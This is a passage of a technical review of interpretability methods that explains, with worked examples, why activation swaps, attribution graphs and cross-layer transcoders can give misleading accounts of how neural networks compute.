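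They also tried the indirect-object task on language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size. An untrained model doesn't meet the theorem's fifth condition, so in practice the test can be even easier to pass than the theorem implies.

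Rotations were more informative. In the largest model, their accuracy followed the model's own performance during training and came close to 100% only at the end. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that a rotation can also learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly, but allowing every map makes the test uninformative, and no principle determines which maps to allow between these extremes.

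### Restricting the map

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and relate it to an older philosophical argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that physical systems trivially implement computations if the mapping is loose enough. Even a contrived map lets a researcher control the network, because each swap produces the predicted answer, and Geiger and colleagues are willing to call this implementation. But they argue that not every true claim of implementation explains much, because a good explanation should also help predict new cases.

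For example, if a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces by judging each pair, the child should be able to solve it with arrows too. A map can support such predictions only if it uses variables native to the system, so that new inputs automatically give them the right values. Linear maps are a reasonable first choice because later parts of a system can easily read linearly encoded information. Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict language models' behaviour on altered tasks.

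They don't think linearity is always the right restriction. Small recurrent networks can store sequences in nonlinear "onion" patterns, where the size of a vector encodes an item's position. But they know of no variable that a pretrained large language model has been shown to encode nonlinearly.

Their reply is too reassuring when it says that Sutter and colleagues found the contrived maps strikingly hard to learn, even with multi-layered invertible networks. This was true only for an algorithm that copies the first object before doing anything else, where accuracy stayed near 50%. The maps for the other algorithms were learnable, even on untrained networks.

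The emphasis on generalisation has better support. On the indirect-object task, the nonlinear map used by Sutter and colleagues succeeded on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the test names differed from the training names. Testing on new pairs of inputs is therefore too weak, and researchers should hold out whole categories, such as names or currencies. They should also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If it scores as well there, the result is not evidence of what training produced.

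A swap test can give a doubtful result even when its map is linear and generalises to new inputs. Suppose a network computes a + b in one neuron and a + b + c in another, both directly from the input, and its output copies the second. A linear map can recover c by subtracting the first neuron from the second. Swapping a + b from 3 to 9 while keeping c at 3 then changes the neurons from (3, 6) to (9, 12), and the network outputs 12. This works for every pair of inputs, but the network never uses the first neuron, so deleting it has no effect on the output.

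Geiger and colleagues discuss a logic circuit with the same structure. They count it as an implementation, though they acknowledge the intuition that it isn't one. Restricting the map to rotations rules out the addition example, because no rotation can change a + b there without changing c. The result can therefore depend on whether the test allows all linear maps or only rotations. Anyone who plans to edit the network should combine these swaps with ablation, which reveals the idle neuron.

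### Many explanations that pass

Rival explanations can also arise without nonlinear maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they searched it in two ways.

The first search ran every possible subset of the network by itself and found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on all the test data. For each circuit, it then listed the ways of reading the neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. There were 535.8 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

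One set of activations can have several meanings. Suppose a neuron's activation is a + b, where each input is 0 or 1. The activation is then the number of inputs that are on, so a threshold of 0.5 gives "a or b" and a threshold of 1.5 gives "a and b". Each further neuron with more than one reading multiplies the number of possible explanations.

The second search started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched their variables. It found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm. A perfect score therefore didn't establish which algorithm the network used or which neurons implemented it.

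As the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. These medians exclude networks where a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

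Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

These totals probably overstate how many different accounts there are, because the researchers count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Adding a superfluous neuron to a circuit can therefore create an incompatible explanation. The two algorithms that both passed perfectly are stronger evidence because their steps differ.

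Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Any explanation that lets someone predict or control a network may be enough if that is their goal. They compare this with classical mechanics, which has two formulations that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who wants to know how the network works needs stricter tests. Choosing the smallest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest testing an explanation by several criteria and requiring it to account for all of the network's states, which includes giving a causal reason for leaving out any component. If two of the remaining explanations predict different results from deleting a neuron, the researcher can also delete it to test those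 predictions.

### Activations that the network never produces

A swap can also succeed for the wrong reason, by putting the network into a state that no input would cause. This can happen even though each swapped value comes from a real input, because the values may not occur together.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that it is hard to swap activations without producing combinations that don't occur naturally. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first value from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. With enough swaps, swapping also produces points outside any other shape except a box whose sides line up with the neurons'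 axes.

Grant and colleagues then tested three common methods on trained models: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping activations using a version of DAS. All three moved activations further from the natural distribution than two natural samples were from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong. For instance, if the next layer ignores the difference, it doesn't affect claims about the output.

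They also built a small network in which the difference does matter. It assigns an input to class A if three ReLU units add up to more than zero, and there are two natural patterns of activations for each class. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes to a class B pattern, to turn it into class A:

| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first pattern | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
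| Class A, second pattern | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either pattern | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first pattern, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second pattern, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention works both times, but in the first case only through unit 3, which is never active on a natural input. A researcher who looked only at the answers would conclude that the shift reproduces how the network recognises class A.

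The same shift can have delayed effects. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a signal from the surrounding context. When the signal is 0.8, class C normally scores −0.2, too low to be chosen. After the first shift, unit 3 raises C's score to 0.3, just above class A's 0.25, and the network answers C. With a weaker signal, the intervention would have appeared to work perfectly. Grant and colleagues recommend repeating interventions in different contexts and reporting how far the activations have moved from natural ones.

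*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags a patched activation if its distance from the average, scaled by the natural variation in each direction, is above 2. That threshold makes sense for one neuron, but for 100 neurons with normally distributed activations, a typical natural activation is about 10 from the average on this scale, so the threshold would flag almost everything. It is safer to set the threshold using the distances of natural activations that weren't used to estimate the average.

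Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by changing how DAS trains its map. For a swap that should produce a + b = 9 and c = 3, they averaged the activations from natural inputs with those values and penalised the swapped activations for being far from that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the activations closer to natural ones without reducing interchange intervention accuracy.

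In a small artificial task, a version of the penalty cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. When maps trained on one set of classes were applied to another, larger distances during training went with lower accuracy on the new set, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy. The evidence that more natural swaps generalise better comes only from such artificial tasks. The average used as the penalty's target may also be unnatural. In the example with three units, the average of the two class A patterns has a total of 0, so the network wouldn't assign it to class A.

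Keeping swaps natural doesn't solve the problem of unrestricted maps. In the addition example, the lookup table could send the swapped coordinates to a point very close to the activations for (4, 5, 3), where the network already outputs 12. The swap would look almost perfectly natural even though the map had done the addition.

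## Testing a replacement model built from sparse features

Swapping activations tests an algorithm that a researcher has already thought of, but nobody has a candidate algorithm for most of what a language model does. Some researchers therefore build a replacement model from transcoders, whose units are easier to interpret than neurons, and look for the algorithm there. But a transcoder can predict a layer's output very well without computing it the way the layer does.

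### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A transcoder usually has many more units than the MLP has neurons, and training keeps most of these units, called *features*, at zero on any one token. A *per-layer transcoder* reads the input x of one MLP and predicts its output y:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

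Each feature has an encoder, which determines when it is active, and a decoder, which is the list of numbers it adds to the output. The first term of the loss works like a hint loss without a regressor. The second term penalises feature activity, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, use *cross-layer transcoders*. Here a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder for that layer and every later one, so it can contribute to many MLP outputs. Training covers all the layers at once:

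loss = Σ_ℓ ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c ‖W_i‖ a_i)

The activation of feature i is a_i, and ‖W_i‖ is the length of the vector made by joining all its decoder vectors end to end. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds about λ to the penalty however active it is, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, they used 30 million features, with 235 active and an error of 21.7%.

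### The full replacement model and the local one

Researchers use these transcoders in two different replacement models, and results for one don't carry over to the other. The full replacement model takes any input and uses the transcoders' predictions in place of every MLP. The local replacement model is built for a single prompt and borrows several quantities from the original model's run on it:

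| | Full replacement model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | Transcoder predictions | Transcoder predictions plus error terms |
| Attention patterns | Computed afresh | Fixed at the original's values |
| Normalisation (the rescaling before each layer) | Computed afresh | Divisors fixed at the original's values |
| Match with the original | Has to be measured | Exact on its own prompt |

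An *error term* is the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction at one layer and one token. Adding it to the prediction gives the real output exactly, by construction. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) uses the same method for image generators and states that none of its substitutions changes the output on the chosen input.

The exact match is therefore no evidence that the transcoder is accurate. Suppose an MLP computes x² and its transcoder computes 2x. On a prompt where x is 3, the MLP outputs 9 and the transcoder outputs 6, so the error term is 3 and the total is 9. A transcoder that output −100 would get an error term of 109 and match just as well. The local replacement model can differ from the MLP only when x changes, because the error term stays fixed. If x rises to 4, the MLP outputs 16, but the local replacement model outputs 8 + 3 =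 11.

These restrictions let researchers calculate exactly how much each feature contributes to each later feature on that prompt. They draw the result as an *attribution graph*, in which the error terms appear as unexplained inputs. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the graph these errors account for. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes does not come from errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens.

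On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score is stricter because errors can enter at every step. If features supplied 80% of the input at each of three steps, only 51% (0.8³) of the influence would trace back to the prompt. Longer paths lose more, which is one reason per-layer transcoders do worse on this score.

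The graphs can also miss the interesting part of a computation. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the answer "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally". It can't show why the model attended to that word, because the graph treats attention patterns as fixed. For a disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from.

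### Why one study reports 50% and another 98.7%

Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the full replacement model's top token matched the original model's. The best result for the 18-layer model was about 50%. One reason it wasn't higher is that the transcoders were trained only on the original model's activations. In the full replacement model, each layer receives the output of earlier transcoders, so small errors push later inputs out of distribution and cause larger errors.

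*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement, between 97.3% and 98.7%, for four Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The study used the per-layer transcoders from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). Each figure averages three tasks of 50 prompts, so 98.7% means 148 of 150 prompts.

The choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference. Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy cases. Mao and colleagues used fixed templates for storing and retrieving facts. In one task, the next word has to be ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. A template like this can make the model very confident, and it takes a larger error to change a confident answer. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, their logits differ by ln 99,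 or about 4.6. If the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, the logits differ by about 0.22. An error of 0.3 in the logit difference could change the second answer but not the first.

The models and transcoders also differ, and the test may differ too. Mao and colleagues describe a local replacement model, which includes error terms, for tracing circuits, but they don't say whether they removed those terms before measuring agreement. If they kept them, agreement would be 100% apart from rounding, however poor the transcoders were. This matters because they use the 98.7% figure to rule out poor transcoders as the reason they found no circuit for two of the three tasks in the smallest model.

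Neither figure measures how good transcoders are in general. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the 50% figure comes from a small model and short texts, and that KL divergence might give a different result. They recommend measuring agreement again for each model and task before relying on a circuit.

### Making the same change in both models

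Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the local replacement model's responses to changes match the original's. To measure it, they changed the activations at one token in both models and compared the effects on later layers. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers.

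The effects differed more in size than in direction between the two models, and the difference in size was greater for larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation is the cause, since the original model rescales its activations after a change and the local replacement model doesn't. They kept the attention patterns fixed in both models, so the test leaves out any effect a change would have had by altering those patterns.

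Other results were more encouraging. On 20 prompts, ablating features in the original model had effects on later features that correlated with the influence shown in the graph (rank correlation 0.72). In the case studies, changing a group of features usually had the expected effect on the output.

These experiments were less demanding than they may sound. Ameisen and colleagues tried each change at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values, because setting them to zero did too little. They also point out that some results are almost guaranteed. Suppose the graph shows A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the probability of a word. Suppressing A is then almost certain to suppress B, because that link follows directly from the fixed weights. The informative result is whether C and the word's probability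 also change.

### A transcoder that memorises an example

A transcoder can differ from its layer even when the layer is simple and the predictions are accurate. Olah used a layer that outputs the absolute value of each input:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Transcoders trained on random inputs, many of them zero, learned almost exactly these two features for each input. Olah then made 5% of the training examples the same point p, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an additional feature that responds to p and outputs p:

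p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The layer treats p like any other input, but the transcoder memorised it because of the sparsity penalty. The faithful solution needs three active features on p, while memorising p needs only one. Olah found that such memorising features form only when both repetition and pressure for sparsity are present, and that the product of the two determines how strongly they form. The ordinary features for the three inputs also changed so that they no longer activated on p.

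A simplified version has three non-negative inputs. The memorising feature adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to every output. The ordinary feature for the first output is ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), and the ordinary features for the other two outputs follow the same pattern.

| Input | Layer's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
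| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

If the training data contained only inputs like the first two rows, this transcoder would have no error. In the third row, lowering the first input lowers all three outputs, which shows that the transcoder uses the wrong mechanism.

A *Jacobian* describes such responses for a whole layer. It is a table of derivatives that gives the rate at which each output changes with each input. At (1, 1, 1), the two Jacobians are:

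layer: [1, 0, 0; 0, 1, 0; 0, 0, 1]

transcoder: [1, 1, 1; 1, 1, 1; 1, 1, 1]

The outputs are identical at this point, but six of the nine derivatives are wrong. Comparing Jacobians also avoids a problem with comparing weights. Reordering or rescaling a ReLU layer's neurons can change its weights without changing its outputs, and in that case the Jacobian doesn't change either.

### Training on the derivatives

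Olah's proposed remedy is to add the squared difference between the Jacobians to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating every derivative in a large layer would take an enormous amount of computation. One can instead pick a random direction v and compare only how the MLP's and transcoder's outputs change after a small step in that direction. The average of ‖(J_MLP − J_transcoder)v‖² over many such directions is proportional to the full penalty.

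In the example, the full penalty is 6, for the six wrong derivatives. If each entry of v is 1 or −1, the estimate is 12 when all three signs agree and 4 otherwise. The signs agree in a quarter of cases, so the average estimate is 12 × 1/4 + 4 × 3/4 = 6.

With this penalty, the memorising feature disappeared from Olah's transcoder, although the ordinary features for the three repeated inputs were still slightly off. The penalty helps because the memorising feature reduces the sparsity loss only by giving the wrong derivatives at p, and those wrong derivatives now increase the total loss.

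A transcoder can sometimes satisfy the Jacobian penalty without becoming more faithful. For example, a feature that computes ReLU(100x − 99.99) has an activation of 0.01 when x is 1, but its derivative there is 100. Features like this can correct the Jacobian while adding almost nothing to a penalty on total activity. Olah found that the tanh penalty helps, because it is closer to counting active features.

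A perfect match may also be the wrong goal. Language models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is spread over several neurons that also serve other concepts. If one active concept involves ten neurons, Olah expects the layer's Jacobian to have one large component for that concept and nine small ones for other concepts. Training the transcoder to reproduce all ten components would make it copy the nine small ones, which are interference that researchers would rather leave out. Olah calls the note preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims.

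### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

Cross-layer transcoders can also be unfaithful by leaving out a step. Ameisen and colleagues noticed a possible case on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia :: Copenhagen:". With per-layer transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange. Its average path length is 2.3 instead of 3.7, which makes it easier to read, but if the original model works this way, the graph misrepresents the mechanism.

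*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, from 2026, demonstrates the problem in a network whose steps are known because the researchers set its weights by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1, in two layers:

first layer: e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

second layer: i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

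If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The second layer outputs 1 only if both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features produced both layers' outputs. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected cases where one of the pairs was equal.

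On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are both 1 in the original, so i is 1. If we set e to 0 after the first layer, i becomes ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. In the replacement model, i is still 1, because the feature that writes it is computed from the inputs and doesn't depend on e. Per-layer transcoders also gave a perfect reconstruction, but their second-layer features take e, f, g and h as input, as the original's second layer does.

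### Why the penalty rewards the shortcut

On that input, a faithful transcoder needs three active features, for e, g and i. If each has an activation of 1 and a decoder of length 1, and c is 1, the penalty is 3 tanh(1)λ = 2.28λ. The shortcut needs one feature that writes all three values. Its joined decoder has a length of √3, giving a penalty of tanh(√3)λ = 0.94λ. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the lower penalty makes training favor the shortcut.

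The researchers emphasise that when a feature writes equally to N layers, the length of its joined decoder grows only with √N, so writing to nine layers is penalised three times as much as writing to one, before tanh reduces the difference further. They suggest adding up the lengths of the separate decoders instead, or limiting how many layers a feature can write to, but hadn't tested either.

Someone who tried the first change on transcoders for Qwen-3 reported little difference in how active features were distributed across layers. This may be because the shortcut's penalty is lower mainly due to having fewer active features, which the change doesn't affect. In the example, the shortcut's decoder has a length of √2 for the first layer, where it writes e and g, and 1 for the second. Adding the lengths raises its penalty from tanh(√3) to tanh(√2 + 1), or from 0.94 to 0.98, while the faithful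 solution's penalty is still 2.28.

### Whether it happens in language models

Nobody knows a language model's true circuits well enough to repeat the test on one, so the evidence for language models is indirect. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number in every layer. In Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, nearly all the contributions to the answer in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while those in the per-layer graphs were spread fairly evenly across layers.

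We would expect this if cross-layer transcoders skip steps, but also if they work as intended. They are meant to represent information once, where it first appears, even if the original model repeats it in later layers. These statistics therefore can't distinguish a feature that legitimately persists through ten layers from a shortcut past ten layers of computation.

In a case study, Gemma 2 predicts "sell" with near certainty after the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph includes features for forms of the word "sell" and others for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features were also active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing these features made the model predict "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

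The researchers found no counterpart to these verb features in the cross-layer graph, which suggests that the model simply recites the licence. The per-layer graph instead suggests that the model combines general grammar with some memorisation. The suppression experiment supports the second explanation, because it changed the original model's output as the features' apparent meaning predicts. But the researchers acknowledge that the intermediate step may be an artefact of the per-layer transcoder.

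### Objections to the Boolean example

One of the two main objections from readers was that the cross-layer transcoder had merely missed a feature in a single case. The researchers replied that such omissions are unlikely to be isolated because the penalty favors them. The calculation above supports their claim about the penalty, but it doesn't measure how common these omissions are in large models.

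The other objection was the prediction view of faithfulness, which asks for an input on which the outputs differ. The reader who raised it suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1. The researchers' transcoder may well fail on some of these, but a better shortcut would not. Consider this formula, which computes the answer in one step:

i = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

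The formula gives the same answer as the two-layer network for all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions. The two differ only on some inputs outside that range. For example, when a = 2, b = −1, c = 0.5 and d = 0, the network outputs 1 and the formula outputs 0.5. A cross-layer transcoder could use this formula for i, compute e, f, g and h correctly, and pass every output test in the normal range. But it would still wrongly predict how editing e changes the network's answer.

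### Sparsified neurons with better outputs and worse reconstruction

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that the transcoder with the lowest reconstruction error does not always give the best replacement model, even though transcoder training rewards accurate reconstruction. Shabalin and Piotrowski built replacement models from the original MLP neurons by keeping only the most active ones on each token, typically about 50, and setting the rest to zero. They counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate features.

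This worked badly at first. The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU), which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the real output, was above 1, so predicting the average output every time would have done better. Training a linear map to correct the result brought the KL divergence from the original model's predictions below that of transcoders, but the FVU was still much higher. Adding more terms to the correction improved the FVU but not the KL divergence. The main comparison used Gemma 3 4B, and the pattern held in other models.

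The disagreement is possible because reconstruction error weights all directions in the output equally, but later layers depend on some more than others. In an earlier example, keeping 99% of the variance still lost a distinction the model needed. Conversely, if later layers use only a direction with 1% of the variance, a candidate that reproduces just that direction has an FVU of 0.99 but leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

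Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. But the comparison is not quite even, because they trained the linear map partly to reduce the KL divergence, whereas standard transcoders are trained only to reconstruct activations sparsely. Part of the neurons' advantage may come from this difference in training. A fairer test would give the transcoders a similar correction.

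Their results on derivatives don't depend on that correction. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity (1 is a perfect match) between the Jacobians of an MLP and its transcoder was about 0.3 at layer 22. Many of the transcoder's features were near copies of individual neurons. These features alone also gave about 0.3, while all the others together gave only about 0.05. Across the late layers, the most active neurons did as well as the full transcoder or better, without any learned correction.

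The copied neurons were also more reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting weights. When each transcoder had 256,000 features, only about 20,400 features in one had a close match in the other, and about 12,600 of those were copies of neurons. A feature that appears in only one of two training runs on the same model is risky to treat as one of the model's own steps.

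Transcoders represented some narrow concepts better than neurons did. The best transcoder feature responded to the phrase itself for 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, while the best neuron did so for almost none. Neurons also produced graphs with lower replacement scores. The choice between them depends on the purpose. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons can already be useful for safety work, for example in steering a model about as well as trained methods do.

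The evidence on cross-layer transcoders is weaker. In two models, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features which relied more on their cross-layer decoders were less similar to any single neuron. They take this as a sign that the connections between layers are unfaithful. But a feature that correctly summarised what neurons in several layers compute wouldn't resemble any one of them either.

### How far to rely on a replacement model

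Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as sources of hypotheses to test in the original model. They are right to, because the full replacement model's top token differed from the original's on half of the test prompts, and the local replacement model matches the original by construction. Barez and colleagues list how to reliably detect unfaithful cross-layer explanations as an open question in the field.

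Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to explain models completely by breaking them into such components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while the company now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text. Lindsey does not consider even these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

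Researchers who use a replacement model can apply three kinds of check. The table shows how each would work on the simplified memorising transcoder and on the one-step formula for the Boolean network:

| Check | Memorising transcoder | One-step formula |
|---|---|---|
| Make the same change in both models | Lowering one input from 1 to 0.9 lowers all three outputs instead of one | Setting e to 0 leaves i at 1 instead of 0 |
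| Compare derivatives | Six of nine are wrong at (1, 1, 1) | The derivative of i with respect to e is 0 instead of 1 |
| Try inputs outside the training data | (1, 1, 0) gives (0, 0, 0) | No difference unless an input is below −1 or above 1 |

On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), derivatives of the answer with respect to the inputs don't distinguish the one-step formula from the original model, because raising a slightly raises i at the same rate in both. The comparison has to use derivatives with respect to an intermediate value. Testing each layer separately is also not enough for a cross-layer transcoder, because the skipped step lies between layers.

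When researchers make the same change in both models, they should report the direction and size of the effect at every later layer, then repeat the test with attention and normalisation allowed to change in response. The changes should include differences that real inputs cause, such as replacing the activations for one landmark with those for another, because an arbitrary change may put both models in states they never normally reach. Even a good match is hard to interpret without a reference, such as a second transcoder trained from different random weights, which shows how much the result depends on the training run.

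Tests of the full replacement model, without error terms, should use inputs that differ from both the transcoder's training data and the prompts used to draw the graph. Repeated texts such as licences should be tested separately with a few words changed, because Olah's example shows that a transcoder may memorise what the original model computes.
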